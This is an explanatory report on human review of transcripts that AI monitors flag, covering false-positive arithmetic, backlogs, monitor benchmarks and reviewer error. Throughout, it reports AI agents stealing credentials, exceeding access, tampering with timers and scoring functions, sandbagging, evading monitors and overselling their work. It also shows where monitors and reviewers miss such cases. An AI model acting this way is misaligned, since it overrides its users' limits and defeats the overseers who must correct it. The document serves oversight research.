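# Human Review of Transcripts Flagged by AI Monitors: Workload and Ways to Reduce It

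## From automated flag to human decision

Companies that deploy AI systems record what those systems do and run automated monitors over the records to look for signs of harm, such as a user seeking help with a crime or the AI system acting against the wishes of the people it works for. A flag is only grounds for suspicion, so people have to read some of the flagged transcripts and decide what happened, but there are usually far more than they can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected figures that the AI developer Anthropic had published about its internal use of its own models. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. These flags come from the company's most-used internal platform alone, and software filters and summarises them before anyone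 reads one.

A transcript is the record of one AI run or conversation. It consists of the messages, the tool calls (commands the model uses to edit a file, search the web or run a program) and, where the developer logs it, the model's written reasoning. A monitor is an automated system, usually a language model or a simpler classifier, that scores transcripts for signs of harm or misbehaviour. A flag is the monitor's mark that someone should look at all or part of a transcript. An incident is one real event or course of misconduct, which may produce many flags or none.

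### The path of one transcript

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on her computer, to repair a failing program. The agent lacks permission to restart a server, so it searches the disk, finds a colleague's password and uses it to finish the job. Anthropic mentions a similar case in its assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An earlier model had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

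Before a person can review a flag, the agent's actions and the monitor's verdict both have to be logged. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that logging the actions is already costly. A bank that recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents would face impractical storage and processing costs, and other companies would hold much of the data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which the verdicts were not logged. Until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones on platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. No flag from the 133 million exchanges affected reached a reviewer, and finding the dangerous ones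 afterwards meant going back to the raw transcripts.

Next, a monitor has to read the log, though it may read only part of it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview described two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, that reviewed internal traffic after the fact. One read only what the agent wrote. The other also read the prompts, and it covered a quarter of the tool-using exchanges from the most common agent software, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. A long run contains many exchanges, so sampling a quarter of them still covers part of most long runs. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

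The monitor scores each transcript and flags those that reach a threshold set by whoever runs it. If the engineer's transcript scores 8 out of 10 for the stolen password, it is flagged at a threshold of 7 but goes unread at a threshold of 9. In April, the monitor that was given only the agent's output flagged 1.2% of the traffic it covered. The monitor that was also given prompts flagged 0.3% in its early version and 1% once it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Anthropic's later rate was lower, at 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts, though the two disclosures may not count the same unit.

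Flags then go into a queue for human review, often after other software has filtered some out. For its prompt-reading monitor, Anthropic used a filter that discarded 95% of flags as common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool that gave a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. People read on the order of 50 transcripts a week across both monitors.

A reviewer who opens the engineer's transcript has to decide whether the flag is justified. The password search looks bad by itself, but the colleague may have told the agent an hour earlier to use that account. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point about banks, where a reviewer needs to know banking to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. If the flag is justified, staff at Anthropic report the behaviour on an internal message channel and decide how much effort it deserves. They may then reverse what the agent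 did, search for similar cases, patch the monitoring or change how the company trains its models.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In their example, a monitor flagged the behaviour of an agent at OpenAI within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

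The number of flags is a poor measure of the number of incidents. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test had all attacked the same target. A reviewer who saw those four transcripts on different days might count them as four incidents. Incidents can also be undercounted. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the monitors flagged the relevant exchanges, but neither incident appeared in the pipeline's final output. Anthropic says this was probably because the later filtering favoured more serious kinds of risk.

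### Why most flags are false

Four quantities determine what a reviewer finds in the queue. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Recall, *r*, is the share of those transcripts that the monitor flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour.

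Precision is easy to confuse with recall and the false positive rate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), which covers the detection of intruders in computer networks, defines all three as conditional probabilities. Recall is the probability of an alert given an intrusion, the false positive rate is the probability of an alert given no intrusion, and precision is the probability of an intrusion given an alert. A false positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 1% of flags are false. Calculating precision from the other two measures also requires the base rate of intrusions.

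Take *N* transcripts. Of these, *N* × *b* are bad, and the monitor flags *r* × *N* × *b* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless, and it flags *f* × *N* × (1 − *b*) of those. Dividing the real flags by all the flags, *N* cancels:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If a company produces 1,000,000 transcripts a day and 1 in 10,000 is bad, 100 are bad and 999,900 are harmless. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 90 real flags and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. The same recall and false positive rate would look respectable on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad transcripts. At 10 minutes each, reading all 10,089 flagged transcripts takes about 1,680 hours a day, a full working day for 210 people.

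The table shows what happens when the false positive rate falls and everything else stays put.

| False positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 23 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 4 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,090 flags a day, and eleven out of twelve are still false. Improving recall hardly changes the share of flags that are false. At a 1% false positive rate, catching every bad transcript would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Because misconduct is this rare, nearly all flags come from harmless transcripts, and the workload depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

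Security engineers have long known this. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high rate of true detections. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate has to be. For half the flags to be real in the example above, the monitor can flag only about one in 11,000 harmless transcripts.

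People who know about the base rate fallacy can still underestimate its effect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper about attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools, explains the fallacy with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate, the same figures as here. Yet when the researchers checked their own models, they found far more false positives than they had expected, and only later traced the excess to the base rate. They advise against pushing false positives down too hard, since that risks missing real attacks, and would rather have analysts sift the surplus. This is sound advice for teams with enough analysts, but in the worked example it would require hiring 210.

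The base rate is mostly unknown for real AI monitors, so nobody can calculate precision from the published flag rates, but those rates give a rough estimate of the false positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that where misuse is rare, most flagged transcripts are harmless, and the share of all transcripts flagged is close to the share of harmless ones flagged. If that holds at Anthropic, its one to two flags per thousand transcripts imply a false positive rate of about 0.1% to 0.2%. The next section covers direct measurements, which need transcripts whose true status is already known.

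Serious incidents can be even rarer than 1 in 10,000. After finding its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar ones. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts. Internet access is usually innocent, so a hit did not imply misconduct, but each one still had to be reviewed. At 10 minutes each, this would have taken one person more than 700 years of working time, so a Claude model reviewed them instead. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. Seven bad runs in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 69 million.

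### Thresholds and the number of readers

Review capacity is the number of flags that the available people can judge properly in a given time. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, this capacity determines the false positive rate that the operator can tolerate, which in turn determines the threshold. The paper cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which only 2% of an AI agent's runs could go to human review.

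Raising a monitor's threshold to fit a small staff lowers its recall. The worked example kept recall at 90% while the false positive rate fell, which takes a better monitor. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same detection system was refitted to different review budgets. It caught 26% of the fraud when it could flag 1% of traffic, 44% at either 5% or 10%, and 69% at 20%. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the false positive rate that goes with it.

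Some monitors cannot meet a tight budget at any threshold that flags anything. Many give only a few possible scores, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10. If 0.5% of harmless transcripts receive a 10, even the strictest threshold that flags anything will flag that 0.5%, which is too many for a team that can handle only 0.1%. *Agentic Commerce Bench* had this problem with its threshold for blocking transactions outright, which was supposed to stop no more than 1% of legitimate sessions. So many of those sessions shared the top score that the only cut-off strictly under the limit would have blocked nothing. The benchmark therefore allowed the rate to exceed the limit, and it reached 1.5% and 1.9% in two of three trials.

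### Backlogs and long transcripts

The improved monitor raises 1,090 flags a day and needs 23 reviewers. If it has only 20, and each clears 48 flags in an eight-hour day, the team clears 960 and leaves 130 unread every day. In general, if *A* flags arrive each day and people clear *C*, and *A* is larger, the backlog grows by *A* − *C* a day until one of those rates changes. After a year of daily work, this team has about 47,000 unread flags. If it reads the oldest first, a new flag waits seven weeks. Borrowing extra staff for a month clears the backlog, but it grows again at the same rate once they leave.

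In practice, review queues stop growing because somebody raises the threshold, discards old flags or starts to read faster. The first two leave flags unread. A later section covers how haste affects reviewers' accuracy.

A team that keeps up in ordinary weeks may fall behind in a bad one. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, even with no new flags, and the agents responsible might still be running during that time. They concede that people could work faster in an emergency but doubt that would be enough. Anthropic's staff normally read 50 transcripts a week, but they may be able to read many more if they drop other work.

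All of this assumes 10 minutes per flag, which is plausible for a short chat but much less so for an agent that has worked for many hours. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme case in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, and one person would need some 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read them all. At that speed, a reviewer would need seven to nine working days to read one million tokens and could read only two or three thousand in 10 minutes.

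To check a flag, reviewers read the passage that the monitor marked and the text around it, not the whole million-token transcript. But the facts that settle a case may be far from that passage, as the colleague's permission was in the engineer's transcript, and reading alone may not settle it. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its first three cybersecurity incidents looked closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, which had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation after staff had studied the models' reasoning more thoroughly, rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. Staff concluded that the models had been biased in how they interpreted signs that the internet was real. Few flags will get that much work, but if the average review time rose from 10 minutes to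 an hour, the number of reviewers needed would rise from 23 to 136.

### Five ways to cut the load

Total review time is the number of items in the queue multiplied by the minutes each one takes. A company can reduce either number, or it can choose which items people review and leave the rest unread.

The most direct way to reduce reviewers' workload is to reduce false flags, through a better monitor, a stricter threshold or a second filter after the first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a version with two cut-offs, in which software decides the clear cases at both ends and people review only the uncertain ones in between. But a filter can also discard correct flags, as probably happened with the deleted computing jobs at Anthropic.

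When one incident sets off many flags, deduplication and clustering can reduce the number of items reviewers see. Deduplication treats several flags as copies and shows reviewers only one. Clustering groups similar transcripts or flags, without assuming they are copies, so that a reviewer can consider the whole group at once. Both methods can over-merge, putting flags from separate incidents into one group. A reviewer who dismisses that group also dismisses an incident that nobody has looked at.

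Reviewers can also spend less time on each item by reading summaries. Anthropic has had a language model summarise interactions and then summarise those summaries, with citations that let a reviewer open the originals. But a summary can omit or misstate a detail that would change the reviewer's decision, and a reviewer who trusts the summary will not check the original.

Prioritisation means deciding the order in which people review flags, and which flags they never review. A better order doesn't change the total work, but it changes which flags people review before time runs out. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes weighing the likelihood that something is wrong, its impact, the effort needed to review it and whether anyone can still do something about it. If the ranking wrongly puts an incident near the bottom, people may review it too late to act, or never review it.

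Reviewing only a sample of transcripts means accepting that some will go unread. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers log perhaps one data packet in a thousand, and they recommend watching high-stakes uses of AI more closely than trivial ones. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common a problem is, and if it includes transcripts the monitor didn't flag, it can reveal problems the monitor missed. But it will usually miss any one rare incident. In the worked example, a random 1% of the day's million transcripts would contain one bad transcript on average, and on more than a third of days it would contain none.

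## How many flags are false: tests of AI monitors on labelled agent transcripts

To measure how often a monitor is wrong, researchers need transcripts that people have already read and labelled for misbehaviour. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, released such a collection in October 2025. MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) holds 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was already using language models to monitor its tests for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, in which an agent does badly on purpose. It wanted to know how well these monitors worked.

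### How METR labelled its transcripts

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by searching old runs for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from a model. A person read each candidate before it went into the collection. A similar search for natural sandbagging found only 32 runs in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left, and no severe cases. METR therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways and had a second model delete any mention of the instruction from the agent's written reasoning. The collection has 1,505 runs made by prompting, so nearly all the misbehaviour in it is staged.

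People fully reviewed 2,690 transcripts. They found one of the listed behaviours in 1,676 and none in the other 1,014. METR presumed that the remaining 8,229 were harmless because it had neither detected nor induced any of those behaviours in them, so people had read only 11% of the transcripts labelled harmless. Based on the transcripts people read, METR expects about 6% of the labels on the unread ones to be wrong. That is about 490 transcripts, more than twice the number of natural examples of misbehaviour METR knew about.

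A labelling error of 6% can double a measured false positive rate. Suppose a monitor catches 87% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On the 8,229 unread transcripts, it would correctly flag about 430 mislabelled ones and wrongly flag about 390 harmless ones. A tester who trusted the labels would count all 820 flags as false and report a false positive rate of 10% instead of 5%. METR avoided this by testing its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

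### What a score of 0.96 means

METR's monitors were ordinary language models with a simple prompt. Each received a transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Every piece included the transcript's first five messages as a reminder of the task.

METR summarised the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

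AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a team with few reviewers can use only the strictest ones. A monitor that ranked 4% of harmless transcripts above every bad one, and the other 96% below every bad one, would have an AUROC of 0.96 but catch no bad transcripts at a false positive rate of 1%. Another monitor with the same AUROC might rank 96% of bad transcripts above every harmless one and the remaining 4% below them all, so it could catch 96% of bad transcripts with no false flags.

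For this reason, METR's results at a fixed false positive rate of 5% are more useful. METR chose that rate because it was roughly what its researchers could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Both figures may overstate how well the monitors work. The monitors only had to separate misbehaviour from entirely harmless runs, which is easier than also telling one kind of misbehaviour from another, and METR says the staged sandbagging was often obvious.

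Some of the misses were obvious too. In one run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster, and the agent instead altered the clock that the scoring script read, so that the elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, scored this run 0. Its stated reason was that the agent had sped up the program by valid means, without interfering with timers.

Hiding the agent's written reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect. It made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, though METR had few suitable runs for that comparison. A reward hack usually leaves code behind, but an agent that decides to fail may show this only in its reasoning. METR doubts that anyone should rely on single transcripts to catch real sandbagging, since a skilful sandbagger would look like a weaker model. Reviewers might have to compare a model's results across many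 tasks.

### Newer monitors and the estimate of prevalence

A year later, the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated these tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, after METR (2026) had used AI to help investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt and ran two of its original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, alongside GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitor caught around 80% of the sandbagging, hardly more than in METR's tests. It also caught nearly all the reward hacking, compared with 87% in METR's tests, but MALT has only about a hundred natural reward hacks, so a difference of a few transcripts would account for much of the apparent gain.

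All the monitors recognised one clear case, in which OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it and edited the scoring function to pass every submission. They missed some harder cases. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do so, but left the prompt unchanged to keep the comparison fair. An operator would have to plan for such refusals, because an unlabelled transcript is easily mistaken for one that the monitor has cleared.

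Hall and Thompson were mainly interested in large-scale monitoring, so they added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They concluded that current models are unsuited to catching nearly every case, because each gain in recall brings more false alarms to review. But they found the same models extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

An estimate of prevalence can tolerate errors that would ruin a search for individual cases, because the errors can be subtracted. If *q* is the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags, and *r*, *f* and *b* are again its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, then *q* = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*). Solving for the base rate gives:

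*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In METR's figures for reward hacking, *r* is 87% and *f* is 5%. At those rates, if the monitor flags 9.1% of a large batch, then about 5% of the batch is bad. This estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are real.

The subtraction works well only when the behaviour is fairly common. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would flag 5.008% of transcripts, and almost all of that is *f*. If the tester has misjudged *f* by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimated base rate shifts by about 12 in 10,000, which is twelve times the true rate. The actual uncertainty is larger, because a 5% rate measured on MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for behaviour found in several transcripts out of a hundred, but it helps little with rare misconduct.

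### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding work

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) covers 8,600 transcripts of people's everyday use of coding agents. Some come from a public dataset called SWE-chat, and the rest are internal traffic at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. The researchers looked for overselling, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or a review without the user's permission.

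Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a long rubric. Another Claude model had drafted the rubrics from plain descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They tried each rubric on 100 random transcripts, spot-checked the cases that the judge rated severe, and compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set. After several rounds, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case against each severe verdict, arguing that the behaviour was absent, and then decide whether the verdict should stand. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubrics again.

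A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, as when an agent put unreviewed code straight into a live product. In SWE-chat, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions (about 95) and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 (about 86). In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627, respectively.

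These rates count the judge's verdicts, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The researchers mainly checked for false positives among the severe cases, where a small error would matter most. If the judge had wrongly marked 1% of harmless SWE-chat sessions as severe, about half of its severe verdicts there would be false. They searched less for cases the judge had missed. Still, the gap between the two sources shows how much a base rate can depend on who uses the agents and for what. A company that used the SWE-chat rate to plan its review team could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more.

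The judge also had to mark a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements of the same transcript would split about evenly. In the rubric's example, an agent added a link to a web page and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The claim was reasonable, because the agent had written the link into the code and the site had updated successfully, but the agent had not checked that the link worked. The rubric counts this as overselling, though not severe. A reviewer with a slightly looser definition of "verified" would call the flag false, and improving the monitor would not settle the disagreement. Marking such cases lets a team count them separately from clear errors.

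### Cheating and honest failure

An agent that cheats and an agent that makes honest mistakes can leave very similar records. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses a small test to find out whether monitors can tell them apart. The agent had to match four orders to their delivery records, and it saw a score equal to the share of listed orders it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. But an agent that made honest mistakes with the quantities and marked every order complete would also get a perfect score.

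To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it and undid the suspected trick, for example by putting the removed orders back on the list. If the score then fell, the trick had inflated it. An honest mistake has no trick to undo, so the score does not change. A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs, of which 14 contained an attempt to cheat, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two because the main test did not cover the only trick in them.

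The monitors in the table read the full log of actions and a list of the changes each action made. One version of the prompt named the two forbidden actions, while the other defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Definition in the prompt | Cheating attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
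| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | Two named actions | 14 | 1 |

With the smaller monitor, prompts that missed less cheating also raised more false alarms. The more capable Gemini model was better at telling cheating from honest failures, but the samples are tiny, and one false flag in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%. When the smaller monitor used the prompt with the named actions, giving it the list of changes as well as the log doubled its false flags on honest failures, from 10 to 20.

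Most of the small monitor's false alarms seem to have been close to indiscriminate, rather than the result of mistaking failure for cheating. In a later experiment with 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, the monitor flagged failures only modestly more often than successes.

The fixed rules did best because they encoded exactly the tricks that the labels covered. Kezendirane therefore added a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, in which the agent completed extra orders from a different batch to raise its percentage. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs. In earlier trials it had usually described the extra orders accurately but classed the run as an unfinished task. The smaller monitor, given the log alone, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A reviewer who checked only whether the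 stated reason was true would have dismissed all 25 correct flags as false.

False alarms also depend on how each model uses the scoring scale. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six inexpensive models the same 5,021 test items and flagged anything that scored above 50 out of 100. The false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which tended to score everything higher. A team that switches models but keeps the same threshold could make its review queue many times longer.

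Many of those items were single answers to a prompt, and the models did worse on agents' transcripts. On MALT and a similar collection, TRACE, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and the share of reward hacking they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in several ways at once, including task type and how people verified the labels. They also left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, so the test does not cover agents that work for hours.

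### When the transcript lacks the deciding fact

Sometimes no monitor could judge a transcript correctly, because what matters happened outside it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' attempts to cheat on three benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It drew on more than 31,000 public runs, and people decided what had happened in 456 of them. A transcript shows the commands that an agent issued, but it may not show which files the agent could reach, which of its changes took effect, what the grader received, or how the score was produced. The BenchShield system records such facts from the infrastructure around the agent.

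One run involved a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent received full marks for a false proof by changing a setting so that the checker skipped its central test. It also tried to alter some stored files from an earlier check, but this failed and did not affect the score. Both acts look suspicious in a transcript, and the record of what the agent submitted shows which one affected the score. If the agent had made only the failed attempt, a monitor's flag would be correct under METR's labels, which count attempts, but false for a team that wanted only cases where cheating had affected the score.

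BenchShield was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had actually used a weakness in the test, while a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate. The lower figure is not necessarily the limit of what transcripts can reveal. Agents cheated in 69% of the runs in the corpus, so on a yes-or-no test with the same mix, labelling every run as cheating would be 69% accurate. The detector's much lower score suggests that it was poorly suited to this purpose or that the test required finer distinctions. METR's monitors performed well enough on other tasks using transcripts alone.

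More records don't remove the need for judgement either. In another task, an agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer or company. In one run it did this from the data provided, and in another it downloaded the hidden answers and copied them into the required format. Both runs got full marks. A log of network traffic can show that the agent downloaded files in the second run, but somebody still has to recognise that they were the answers and that using them was forbidden.

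### From test sets to deployment

Test sets contain far more misconduct than ordinary traffic because researchers looked for it or produced it. METR says that the frequencies in MALT don't indicate real base rates. This difference strongly affects precision, as the formula given earlier shows. In the next table, recall and the false positive rate stay at METR's figures for reward hacking, 87% and 5%, and only the share of bad transcripts changes.

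| Source of the base rate | Share of bad transcripts | Precision | False flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchShield's corpus | 69% | 97% | 0.03 |
| MALT, reviewed part | 62% | 97% | 0.04 |
| Kezendirane's main test | 24% | 85% | 0.2 |
| SWE-chat, severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 25% | 3 |
| Assumed, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 57 |
| Assumed, 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 575 |

In the earlier example of a million transcripts a day, this monitor would correctly flag 87 transcripts and wrongly flag about 50,000, enough to occupy more than 1,000 reviewers. A company with that much traffic would need a far stricter threshold than METR's.

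The table uses the same error rates for every setting, but they probably vary. A false positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless transcript, so it will be lower in deployment if routine office work contains fewer borderline cases than MALT's difficult tasks. Transluce's traffic offers some evidence that a strict standard can produce very few false flags. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, which means one session at most, so its false positive rate for that behaviour on that traffic was probably below 0.2%. It is unclear whether the rate was equally low on SWE-chat.

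MALT is too small to verify false positive rates as low as a large deployment requires. Among its 1,014 harmless transcripts, a rate of 0.1% amounts to a single false flag. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3%, the 95% upper limit given by dividing three by the sample size. In the million-transcript example, half the flags would be real at a false positive rate of one in 11,000. By the same rule, testers would have to run a monitor on about 33,000 harmless transcripts without one false flag to show that it achieves that rate. Confirming by hand that all of those transcripts were harmless would take 5,500 hours at 10 minutes each.

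When misconduct is rare, a company can measure false positives with less human review by running the monitor on its ordinary traffic and having people read only the flagged transcripts. The number of flags they judge to be false, divided by the total number of transcripts monitored, is almost equal to the false positive rate, and the share of flags they judge to be real is the precision. This method can't measure recall, because nobody reads the bad transcripts that the monitor missed. Measuring recall still requires transcripts already known to be bad, and MALT has 103 that show unprompted reward hacking.

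## How false alarms and long queues affect reviewers' accuracy

A company that measures its monitor by having people read the flags treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. If reviewers wrongly dismiss some real flags, the company will underestimate how much misconduct there is and fail to act on incidents the monitor caught. Such mistakes can be expected because most flags are false, more are always waiting, and reviewers often see the monitor's verdict before forming their own.

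Psychologists have studied all of these conditions using X-rays, letters on a screen, driving scenes and text annotations, but not the records of AI agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building and running AI systems that write code, notes that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. The experiments show which errors a company should test its reviewers for, but those errors may be much larger or smaller with transcripts.

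### When few flags are real

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search displays of pictured objects for a tool, and varied how often a display contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

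The prevalence a reviewer faces is the share of flags that are real, which is the monitor's precision. In the worked example of a million transcripts a day, the three false positive rates gave precisions close to the three prevalences that Wolfe and colleagues tested. The next table shows what would happen if reviewers missed real flags as often as the participants in that study missed tools. In every row, the monitor flags 90 of the day's 100 bad transcripts.

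| Monitor's false positive rate | Share of flags that are real | Miss rate at the nearest tested prevalence | Bad transcripts that reviewers confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 30% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 16% | 76 |
| 0.01% | 47% | 7% | 84 |

All the monitors have the same recall, but reviewers confirm a third more bad transcripts with the best monitor than with the worst. The miss rates come from a different task, so these numbers only illustrate how false flags could cause reviewers to miss real ones even if they read every flagged transcript.

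Some of this change in judgement is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the agent misbehaved as if it did not. If half of the flags in the queue are real, this one has a 91% chance of being real, but if only one in a hundred is real, the chance is 9%. A reviewer who wants to be correct as often as possible is right to confirm the flag in the first case and dismiss it in the second. But a company may mind a missed password theft far more than a wasted hour of investigation, and would then want reviewers to investigate even when the chance is only 9%.

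Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), offered a less worrying explanation of the effect: people had noticed many of the rare targets but had already pressed the key for "absent", because they were answering in less than three seconds on average and "absent" was nearly always right. In their experiment, 20 people each searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, clothes, fruit and birds. Half of the participants could not change an answer, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools when tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays. The other half could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between these rates were not statistically significant.

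A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a transcript is unlikely to dismiss it by reflex, but one who skims a list of short summaries might. Fleck and Mitroff made the same argument about radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, and cited a study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

A later study in a working clinic, however, found that radiologists missed cancers far more often when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all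 six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have narrowed the gap between the settings. Other medical results are mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no prevalence effect even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Still, the clinical study resembles transcript review more closely than the others, because trained people judged ambiguous material as part of their jobs. Its results suggest that expertise and extra time don't reliably protect against the effect.

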